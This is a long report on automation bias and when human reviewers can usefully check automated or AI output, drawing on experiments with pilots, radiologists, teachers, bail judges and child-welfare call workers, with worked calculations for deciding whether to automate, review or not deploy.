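*Average per student. The total without the aid appears to count the six events in the second row as correct.*

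Students noticed almost all of the six unannounced events without the aid, but missed about two in five with it. (Skitka reports in the discussion that they noticed 65%, but the averages in the results work out at 59%.) They also followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than students without it by about five events, because it helped them with the 88 it got right. According to the published abstract, people without the aid did better, which is true of the events the aid failed to announce but not overall. Someone choosing between this aid and none should therefore choose the aid.

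However, the students added little as a check on the aid. They scored 88.67, while someone who obeyed every instruction and did nothing otherwise would have scored 88. They avoided or repaired 5.64 of the aid's 12 errors (47%), but mishandled almost five of the 88 events it announced correctly. These failures cancelled nearly all the benefit of the errors caught, though most were probably slips made while steering rather than deliberate overrides.

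Students who had the aid underestimated it, so excessive faith in it does not adequately explain their errors. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. So people can rate a system as fairly unreliable and still behave as if it will tell them when to look. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation, and because the students were questioned afterwards, they may have described their responsibility in a way that excused their mistakes.

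In a second experiment, with 144 students, working in two-person crews did not significantly reduce errors. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. This should worry an organisation that plans to add a second reviewer, though the second crew member also had 75 multiplication problems to do and could not press the buttons. Two people might do better if they reviewed each case separately, without seeing each other's answers.

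### Pilots and radiologists

Students have little at stake in a simulated flight, so professionals may not make the same mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a simulator in 1998. When a false warning of an engine fire appeared, every pilot shut the engine down, even though the other engine instruments looked normal.

A pilot might reasonably shut down an engine even if the fire warning was probably false, because a real engine fire can destroy an aircraft and an airliner can fly on its remaining engine. The pilots' errors of memory are harder to excuse. When they described their decisions afterwards, 67% recalled at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

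An organisation cannot rely on reviewers' own accounts of what they checked. A pilot who falsely remembers a second sign of fire will sincerely report that the warning was confirmed, and a loan officer may remember reading a bank statement that was never in the file. Telling some of the pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference to it.

Alberdi and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, studied the opposite error, in which the software fails to mark a cancer. They showed experienced readers of mammograms a set of images that included many such cancers. Readers who worked without the software's marks detected 46% of these cancers, while a separate group who had the marks detected 21%.

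These were difficult cancers, since even readers without the software missed more than half. The researchers had also chosen a set in which the software failed unusually often, so the figures don't show how many cancers a screening clinic would miss because of it. If the software failed to mark 10 cancers in every 100, and detection of those fell from 46% to 21%, readers would miss between two and three more cancers. To make up for that, the software's marks would have to help readers find at least that many more among the other 90. Such losses may partly explain why American clinics found no more cancers after adopting the software.

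Experience seems to protect reviewers only partly from wrong suggestions. When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong suggestions for classifying mammograms, accuracy fell at every level of experience, though less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions.

### Not looking, not taking in, and discounting

A reviewer can miss an error because they never look at the evidence, look at it without taking it in, or take it in but give it too little weight. All three appear in the records as an approved mistake, but they probably need different remedies. For example, a larger warning could help a nurse who never looked at the patient's allergy record, but would do little for one who read it and assumed the program had already accounted for it.

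Eye movements provide the most direct evidence that reviewers sometimes fail to look at the information they need to check. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eye movements of air traffic controllers using an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed, controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it. Not looking probably also explains many of the students' misses in Skitka's experiment, where a red gauge was visible for only ten seconds.

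But putting information where people will look at it is not always enough for them to notice errors. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the engine gauges to the centre of the flight simulation's screen, and people were still poor at detecting failures when the program's reliability was constant.

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues found clearer evidence that people can look at information without taking it in. Their participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with help from a program that diagnosed faults. They had to open each reading on the screen to see it, which left a record of what they had checked. After a series of correct diagnoses, the program gave a wrong one. About half of the people who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error.

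Few people made this mistake, so "about half" is only a rough estimate. The finding still matters because many organisations record whether a reviewer opened the supporting documents and treat this as proof of a check. They can use such a log to identify reviewers who didn't open the documents, but not to tell whether the others thought about what they saw.

Some of Manzey's participants may have understood the readings and trusted the program anyway, which the record of opened readings cannot rule out. This would be discounting, which can be reasonable when an aid flags nothing as well as when it makes a recommendation. Suppose a radiologist thinks a faint spot has a 30% chance of being cancer, and the software marks 90% of cancers and 40% of harmless spots that look like this one. Among 1,000 such spots, the software would leave 30 cancers and 420 harmless spots unmarked. If it leaves this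 spot unmarked, the chance of cancer therefore falls to 30 in 450, or about 7%, and the radiologist might reasonably decide against further tests.

The same reasoning fails if the software is worse than the radiologist believes. If it marked only half of the cancers, 150 would be unmarked, and an unmarked spot would have a 26% chance of being cancer. The software missed many of the cancers in the set Alberdi's readers were given, so readers who took a missing mark as reassurance were likely to make mistakes. They would have done better to record their own opinion of each spot before seeing the marks, but in a clinic where the software rarely missed a cancer, ignoring missing marks would have made them somewhat less accurate.

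### Teachers who could see the right mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The experiment made the right mark very easy to find, because teachers had a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested one was too harsh, while others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested one was too generous. The researchers also randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI system, although no AI system had marked the work.

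The main measure was the average distance between the teacher's final mark and the fair one. Leaving the 5 unchanged would give a distance of 3.

| Suggested mark | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh marks, the teachers ended up further from the fair mark when they thought the 5 came from AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the distance grew by 22%, or 0.30 of a mark (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), after adjusting for differences such as the teachers' subjects and counties. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by only about 14%. For generous marks, the label made no statistically significant difference.

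The headline of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, greatly overstates these results. The teachers gave more weight to AI only when the mark was too harsh. They generally rated the AI marker less favourably than the human one, and on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students. As in Skitka's experiment, what people said about the system poorly predicted what they did with its output.

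Teachers corrected the generous marks about equally well under both labels, but on average they still finished almost two marks away from the fair mark, further than for the harsh marks. The confidence interval for the effect of the AI label on generous marks is wide, from a reduction of 0.63 to an increase of 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks is still possible.

The errors were large under both labels, which seems more important than the difference between them. Suppose, to simplify, that every teacher who saw the harsh mark either corrected it to 8 or left it at 5. The averages would then mean that 46% left a colleague's mistake alone and 53% left the AI's, so replacing the AI with a human colleague would fix only a small part of the problem. No group marked the exercise without seeing a suggested mark, so we can't tell how much the suggested 5 influenced teachers and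 how much they disagreed with the scoring.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. This is plausible, since a strict marker can seem more careful than a lenient one, but the evidence is weak. Teachers rated the marker only after giving their own mark, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged might have called the AI competent to justify that choice. The researchers also report that teachers thought the human marker more able than the AI in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that teachers kept the AI's harsh marks because it seemed more competent. They describe this part of their evidence as suggestive.

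They also found clear effects of the AI label among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but not among their older, less educated or less confident colleagues. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them may be due to chance, and choosing reviewers on this basis would be premature.

The list showed which answers were right, so most of the teachers' errors probably came from discounting that evidence or not bothering to use it. Ordinary marking is harder to check, and the researchers note that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make teachers rely either more or less on the suggested mark. The participants also received no personal reward, only a €0.50 charity donation for each completed survey, and no real student was affected.

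### How success wears down checking

Psychologists originally studied complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* combines them in one model centred on attention. The model starts from a person's tendency to check too little, which depends on the person, the working conditions and the system's behaviour. Skipping a check usually has no consequences because the system was right, so the person becomes more likely to skip the next one. Noticing a failure makes them more careful for a while.

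A reviewer who checks less notices fewer failures, and so has fewer reminders to check. Suppose a program makes 20 errors a month. A reviewer who properly examines half of the outputs will see about 10 of them. If the reviewer starts examining only a tenth, they will see about two, and the program will appear to have improved though it has not changed. Unless someone else counts the other 18, the reviewer's experience will support checking less.

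The model fits the experiments well, but it includes so many influences that it is hard to use for predictions. A hospital could not use it to work out whether its pharmacists will catch 30% or 80% of dosing errors. It is more useful as a guide to what the hospital should check, such as how many other tasks the pharmacists have and how often they find out that the program was wrong.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies published since 2015, with 19,774 participants in total. They cite earlier evidence that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that mental load matters more than the number of tasks. This complicates the view that people become complacent mainly when they have several tasks. Checking one long contract can be as demanding as steering and managing fuel together. The near-perfect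 detection in the 1993 experiment may therefore be due as much to the simple gauges as to the absence of other work.

People are more likely to accept an output without an adequate check when it is hard to verify, but they accept fewer wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verification. An organisation would therefore want to reduce the time and effort needed to check whether an output is right, while getting reviewers to do more of the checking that remains. Making the evidence harder to find would demand more effort from reviewers without necessarily improving their checks.

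Romeo and Conti also conclude that explaining an AI's output often makes it more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Their review is better evidence about what influences automation bias than about how common it is, because they searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance" and excluded studies that did not focus on these problems. Their search would probably have missed an experiment in which people used an AI well if the paper never mentioned over-reliance.

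### Is it reasonable to check less?

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor instruments, argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Nobody can look at every instrument all the time, so even an ideal monitor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers first have to work out how often a person ought to look, given how reliable the system is and how serious a missed failure would be. They considered a person complacent only if they looked less often than that, and too sceptical if they looked more often, because the extra checks waste attention that other tasks need.

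Suppose a clerk checks invoices from a program that gets 1% of them wrong. Each check takes two minutes, and each missed mistake takes an hour to fix later. Checking 100 invoices would take 200 minutes and save at most 60, so the clerk would be right to stop checking, even though the catch rate would then be zero. If each mistake took ten hours to fix, the same checks would save up to 600 minutes and the clerk should do them.

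This is a strong objection to blaming reviewers for every miss, and it also applies to some of the evidence here. The students who relied on the aid in Skitka's study scored higher overall than those who had none. Parasuraman's participants also had to steer and manage fuel, and the 33% figure alone does not show that they should have spent more time watching the gauges.

Even so, the objection does not fully explain Skitka's results. Students with the aid did not follow the moving target significantly more accurately than students without it, as we would expect if they had looked at the gauges less in order to steer better. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the six events while doing the same steering. The students with the aid therefore seem to have been less vigilant, with little benefit to the rest of their work.

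Manzey's group answered Moray more directly. For each diagnosis in the spacecraft simulation, they listed the readings needed to verify it and compared this list with the readings participants opened. On average, participants opened fewer than they needed. This measures checking separately from whether anyone caught an error, as Moray wanted. But full verification is the right standard only if every diagnosis warrants it. If the program were right 999 times in 1,000 and its mistakes were harmless, opening every reading needed for verification would be too sceptical.

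A reviewer who saves three minutes by approving a benefit refusal unread may be acting sensibly from their own point of view, particularly if they have a daily target to meet, but the claimant loses a month's rent if the refusal was wrong. The result of Moray's calculation depends on whether it includes the claimant's loss, and an organisation that wants the reviewer to include it has to allow time for the check.

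Sidney Dekker, a researcher on safety and human error, went further and questioned whether complacency explains anything. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), he and Erik Hollnagel argued that it is a folk term that replaces one label with another. For example, an investigator may conclude that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. Such an explanation cannot be proved wrong and does not help anyone decide what to change.

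That is a fair criticism of many accident reports. It is less fair to experiments that record participants' eye movements or which readings they opened. Such records can show that a person who missed an error had checked as much as anyone else. Manzey's results showed this for some participants, so their mistakes need another explanation. The idea of complacency also leads to predictions that could have proved wrong, such as that people would catch more failures when they had no other task.

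*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on Dekker's website, returns to Bainbridge and argues more broadly that human factors specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to control, when it is an asset that their own solutions depend on. The experiments in this field are poorly suited to testing that claim because they give participants a known set of faults with a known right answer, so departing from the procedure can only lower the score. At Digital, by contrast, R1 improved because a plant manager objected to diagrams that its designers had considered correct.

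Dekker's criticism is most useful when something has gone wrong and a manager wants to know why. Calling the reviewer complacent suggests a reprimand. If the reviewer had 90 seconds per case and opened only one of the four documents, the workload was probably the problem. If the reviewer opened all four and still approved the refusal, the cause may be how the documents presented the evidence or how much the reviewer trusted the program. A manager can test these explanations by giving other reviewers the same case with more time, or without the program's answer, and seeing whether they catch the error.

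## Deciding whether a human reviewer can add anything

Extra time or a clearer display is wasted on a reviewer who has no means of telling that an output is wrong. Before designing a review, an organisation should therefore find out whether a person could improve on the system at all. That depends on four conditions:

- The person has relevant information that the system lacks.
- The person and the system make different mistakes.
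- The verification cost, meaning the time and effort needed to establish whether an output is right, is affordable.
- The person has the authority to change or stop the output.

A reviewer who is wrong whenever the system is wrong can't correct its mistakes, however much time and authority they have. When a person's mistakes do differ from the system's, the most common reason is probably that the person has extra information, though they may also reason better from the same evidence.

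### The average result of combining people and AI

On average, people and AI together do worse than the better of the two would do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from more than 100 experiments. The combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores.

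Combining people with AI improved performance when the people were better than the AI and worsened it when the AI was better. This supports Bainbridge's doubts about asking staff to check a computer that outperforms them.

This benchmark is demanding because the better performer, person or AI, is chosen after the results are in, and chance makes the better of two scores look slightly too good. Even so, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better performer. The shortfall is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results. Most of the experiments never tested the AI alone, so they can show that it helps people but can't show that people improve its results.

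AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any one workplace. Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

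### Information that the system lacks

A reviewer is best placed to correct a system when they have information it lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information, such as a patient's history, that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

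The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the image, although both drew on much of the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training or design can correct these mistakes, cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. So when a person has information that the AI lacks, it may be better to let them decide the case themselves than to have them review the AI's answer.

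Child welfare staff have used their own knowledge to depart from a program's faulty output. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to "screen in" (send for investigation) reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report.

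The county later discovered that live database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so a family with a long official record could look as if it had none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. The researchers recalculated what the tool should have shown, which let them see how workers had behaved when the score was wrong.

Workers were less likely to follow a score that misstated the risk. In particular, they screened in more of the cases the tool had underestimated. They had heard the call and could look up the county's records on the family, so they could probably see some of the history the tool had counted as zero.

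This is encouraging evidence from real decisions, but data faults are unusually easy for a person to spot. If the tool had been wrong because nobody could have predicted what would happen to a family, the records would not have helped the worker notice the error. A score also counts as wrong here if it differs from the one a working tool would have shown. The finding doesn't by itself show that the workers' decisions were better for the children, or how often they overrode correct scores.

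### Different mistakes

Shi and colleagues measured how much people's mistakes differ from a model's on tasks that resemble overseeing AI, such as judging whether a robot's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. For each item, they compared the answer from Anthropic's Sonnet model with the most common answer among the people, usually three, who worked without AI help.

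| Share of all items | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The model alone is right on 65.3% of the items, and replacing all its answers with people's answers would lower accuracy to 62.5%. Always choosing the right answer when either the model or the people had it would raise accuracy to 78.0%. People could therefore add at most 12.7 percentage points, and achieving that full gain would require knowing which items to give them.

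The researchers tried automatic rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's, mostly by comparing the person's confidence with the model's. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

People were a more useful source of different answers than a second AI model. On items held back for testing, pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini gave a best possible accuracy of 74.9%, while pairing either model with people gave 78% to 79%. An organisation that replaces its reviewers with another model may therefore lose some corrections, though the gap could narrow or widen as models change.

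The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models often make mistakes, so 12.7% is not an estimate for ordinary office work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used different tasks and a model that was much more accurate than the participants. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items. Choosing between the human and model answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

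Showing people the AI's suggestions made their mistakes more like the AI's. In one version of Shi and colleagues' experiment, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. They answered 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong correctly, compared with 36.7% for people without help. On the items Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher than that of people without help. Overall accuracy barely differed, at 61.7% with help and 62.5% without, but the share of all items on which people could correct the model fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

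A second kind of help had a similar effect. Gemini split each question into smaller ones and usually answered them too. On the items Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 21.8% with this help and 36.2% without it, but overall accuracy was two percentage points higher with it.

These are observational comparisons. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people to conditions at random, so part of the difference may come from differences between the participants. The assistants also had no web search, while the comparison models could search for some of the factual questions, so some of the assistants' suggestions were probably worse than those models' answers.

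Still, the suggestions seem to have been persuasive. On the lie-detection items, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, less often than if they had picked at random from up to three candidates. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they must have found the same wrong answer convincing, either because of the reason beside it or because it was a natural mistake.

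Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this when they showed people the model's two most likely answers on items where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's suggestion was correct and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

### When the same evidence counts twice

The radiologists in Agarwal's study made mistakes partly because they counted shared evidence twice, which can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a claims officer initially considers a claim equally likely to be fraudulent or honest. On its own, a missing bank statement would make fraud three times as likely as honesty, while a letter from the claimant's employer would make honesty five times as likely as fraud. Together they put the odds of fraud at 3 to 5, or about 38%, so the officer should pay.

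A program that uses only the bank records then reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour of fraud. This gives the officer no new information. If the officer treats the report as fresh evidence, the odds of fraud become 9 to 5, a probability of 64%, and the officer wrongly refuses the claim.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a model of this problem. Someone who ignores the overlap completely decides by adding up:

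own evidence + trust × AI's evidence

Each piece of evidence is the logarithm of the odds of fraud, so a positive total favours fraud over honesty. Trust is the weight the claims officer gives the program's evidence, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (full weight). The officer's own evidence is −0.51 and the program's is 1.10. With full trust, the total is 0.59 and the officer refuses the claim. With trust of 0.25, the total is −0.24 and the officer pays it.

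Too little trust can therefore protect a person from an AI that mostly repeats what they already know. With full trust, a weak AI can make its user less accurate once more than half of its evidence overlaps with theirs. With trust of 0.5, the overlap has to exceed three-quarters. But low trust also means the person gains less from a strong AI, so as the AI improves, it sooner becomes more accurate alone than the two are together.

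When a person and an AI share most of their evidence, combining their judgments helps only if they have similar amounts of evidence. If a fully trusting user already has 90% of the AI's evidence, the AI makes the user's judgments worse unless it has at least 80% as much evidence as the user. Once the AI has about 7% more evidence than the user, it does better alone. In this model, the harm comes entirely from how people combine evidence, because someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI's evidence than without it.

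Kong and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment in which 315 people answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Those who saw answers from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4%. Those who saw answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8b reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

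On average, people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have, which is good evidence of undertrust. The experiment provides little evidence about double-counting, because the estimated overlap between people's evidence and the AI's was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. That is far too low to test the prediction that a weak AI makes people's judgments worse when it relies on evidence they already have.

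It also shows the limits of telling people to trust an AI more. Participants followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that followed it in about 92% raised accuracy by 2.6 points but still scored just below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, a rule built in the same way did 1.4 points worse than the participants. The participants could read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only the participants' stated confidence and how often Llama got each question right.

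### A check that the reviewer can afford

A reviewer may be able to find an error in principle but not in the time available. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied an extreme case, in which pilots in a simulator had to deal with ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, and a pilot has little time to work out where the ice is. Some of the pilots had an aid that was sometimes wrong.

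Pilots did better with an aid for diagnosing ice than without it when its advice was correct, but worse when its advice was wrong. They had full control of the aircraft and were free to ignore the aid, but checking its advice would have meant diagnosing the ice themselves.

Whether such an aid does any good overall depends on how often it is right. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots stall in 30% of encounters without the aid, in 18% when its advice is correct and in 89% when its advice is wrong. If the aid is right with probability p, the expected stall rate is 18% × p + 89% × (1 − p). For this to be lower than 30%,

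p > (89 − 30) ÷ (89 − 18) = 59 ÷ 71 ≈ 0.83

With these rates, the aid would have to be right more than about 83% of the time to reduce stalls. Correct advice lowers the stall rate by 12 percentage points and wrong advice raises it by 59, so one wrong recommendation cancels the benefit of about five correct ones. Pilots using an aid that is right 80% of the time would stall in about 32% of encounters, slightly more than with no aid. If the aid were right 95% of the time, they would stall in about 22%.

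This calculation assumes the three stall rates stay fixed, but they may change. Pilots who rarely see the aid fail may check it less. If they then stalled every time it was wrong, it would have to be right about 85% of the time. Pilots who had often seen it fail might ignore it, which would limit both the harm and the benefit. An organisation can do the same calculation with its own error rates for staff working without the system, with correct output and with wrong output.

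Breaking a task into smaller questions can make checking easier, but the questions must still cover what the reviewer is looking for. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, it helped people answer questions about long texts but failed on all three sets of deception tasks. The researchers think the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was deceiving anyone. These results come from small groups of items, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

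In office work, the time a proper check takes also determines whether the system saves time overall. If an officer takes 20 minutes to decide a claim unaided and 18 minutes to verify the program's decision, reviewing every claim saves two minutes on each but risks the officer adopting the program's mistakes. A three-minute review would save far more time, but the organisation would have to measure its catch rate separately.

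### Authority, and what reviewers do with it

A reviewer who finds an error needs to be able to act on it. The Allegheny tool labelled its highest-risk cases "mandatory screen-in", and call workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow wrong scores even when they needed this approval. Requiring approval therefore doesn't necessarily make review ineffective, but it does make a high score harder to override than a low one, because workers could investigate a low-scoring case without asking anyone.

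Reviewers with formal authority to reject a recommendation can also face personal consequences for doing so. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This result is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may expect less blame if the algorithm recommended release, and more if it recommended against it.

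Letting a reviewer override a system does harm when the reviewer has no better grounds for the decision than the system had. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated how well bail judges did when they overrode an algorithm. Nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have caused trouble if released, so the researchers had to develop new methods to measure this. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

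Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 defendants, 100 of whom would miss court or commit an offence. A judge who detains 50 of the 1,000 at random will stop about 5 of those 100 and needlessly jail about 45 other people. A judge with useful knowledge of the defendants might stop 20 while detaining the same number.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. The decisions come from a single American city in a period that began in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, so the 10% figure may not apply elsewhere. Judges may also override the algorithm for legitimate reasons that a measure of defendants' later conduct doesn't capture.

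Making judges more answerable to the public did little to improve outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little.

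An organisation with many reviewers could try to find its own equivalent of the successful 10% and give them the difficult cases. It would need a long record for each person, because a reviewer whose overrides are no more accurate than a coin flip has about a one-in-four chance of getting at least 12 out of 20 right.

The two studies measured different things, so the judges' seemingly much worse results aren't directly comparable with the call workers'. The call workers faced errors caused by a database fault, and the researchers compared the displayed score with a corrected one. The judges had to predict what defendants would do, which nobody can do reliably. Together, the studies support giving reviewers authority to correct errors that they have the evidence to recognise, but they don't support inviting reviewers to override a prediction on a hunch.

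### Automate, review or leave the system out

To choose between staff working alone, the system working alone and staff reviewing the system, an organisation can compare how each performs on similar recent cases. It should count harm and staff time as well as errors, and look at different kinds of case separately, since a reviewer may be useful for some and harmful for others.

Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, while staff working alone get 60 wrong. Of these claims, 100 include a letter that the program cannot read, and they account for 30 of its errors. Reviewers correct 24 of the 30 but make 2 correct decisions wrong, leaving 8 errors. On the other 900 claims, reviewers have no extra information. They correct 8 of the program's 20 errors but make 18 correct decisions wrong, leaving 30 errors.

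Reviewing every claim would therefore leave 38 errors, fewer than the program or the staff would make alone. Reviewing only the claims with letters would leave 28 errors and take about a tenth of the time, if all claims take equally long to check.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automate, with regular audits | The system alone does less harm than staff alone, review does not reduce that harm enough to justify its cost, and no law or right to be heard requires a person | A program reads typed forms more accurately than staff, who have only the same forms to check them against |
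| Review all | All four conditions hold in nearly every case, and review reduces harm across the different kinds of case by more than it costs | A pharmacist can see test results that the dosing program lacks, has time to check each dose and can change it |
| Review some | The four conditions hold only for cases that the organisation can identify in advance, and the system is good enough to handle the rest alone | Officers review the claims with letters that the program cannot read |
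| Do not deploy | Staff alone do less harm than the system does, with or without review, or the system's mistakes are intolerable and reviewers cannot catch them in time | The icing aid in the worked example is right only 80% of the time, and pilots have no time to check it |

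## Setting how much the reviewer must check

An organisation that has people review a system's output must decide how much of it to send them. The amount affects both the cost of review and how well people do it. Reviewers tend to dismiss warnings when most are false, stop looking sooner when problems are rare, and skim or skip cases when there are too many to read.

### When most alarms are false

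Suppose a system screens 10,000 cases, of which 1% have a problem. It flags 90% of the cases with a problem (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 90% of the cases without one (its specificity). It flags 90 of the 100 cases with a problem, but also 990 of the 9,900 without one. The reviewer receives 1,080 flagged cases, of which only about 8% have a problem.

| Cases with the problem | Specificity | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
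|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

*Per 10,000 cases, with 90% sensitivity.*

Making the system more sensitive would barely help here. Even if it flagged all 100 problem cases, only 9% of its flags would be correct.

People answer alarms less often when fewer of them are real. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were real. A reviewer who responded to the 1,080 alarms at that rate, picking at random, would investigate about 90 of them and find 7 or 8 of the 90 real problems. Experienced reviewers do better because they can recognise many false alarms at a glance.

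Drug-safety alerts show how hard it is to tell good dismissals from bad ones. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn of an allergy, an interaction or an unsuitable dose. The doctor can override the warning. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in 2020 and found almost the same range, 46% to 96%.

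Many of these overrides are justified. A doctor may know that the patient has taken the two drugs together for years without trouble. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged from 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors in outpatient clinics overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Experts considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. The override rates alone would not have revealed this difference.

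Wong and colleagues (2018) followed 2,448 alert overrides in intensive care, of which 82% were appropriate. Actual or potential injuries from drugs followed about 16 in every 100 inappropriate overrides and 3 in every 100 appropriate ones. Because appropriate overrides were so much more common, they preceded roughly 55 of the 130 or so actual or potential injuries. A hospital can reduce alerts by removing the kinds that doctors nearly always override for good reasons, but it should keep the kidney alerts and find out why doctors dismiss them.

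### When the problem is rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even if no alarm distracts them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

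When targets are rare, people stop searching each picture sooner and need more evidence before reporting a target. They also raise fewer false alarms, while their ability to tell pictures with a target from those without one stays about the same.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms showing cancer into a clinic's ordinary work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same mammograms in a set where half showed cancer.

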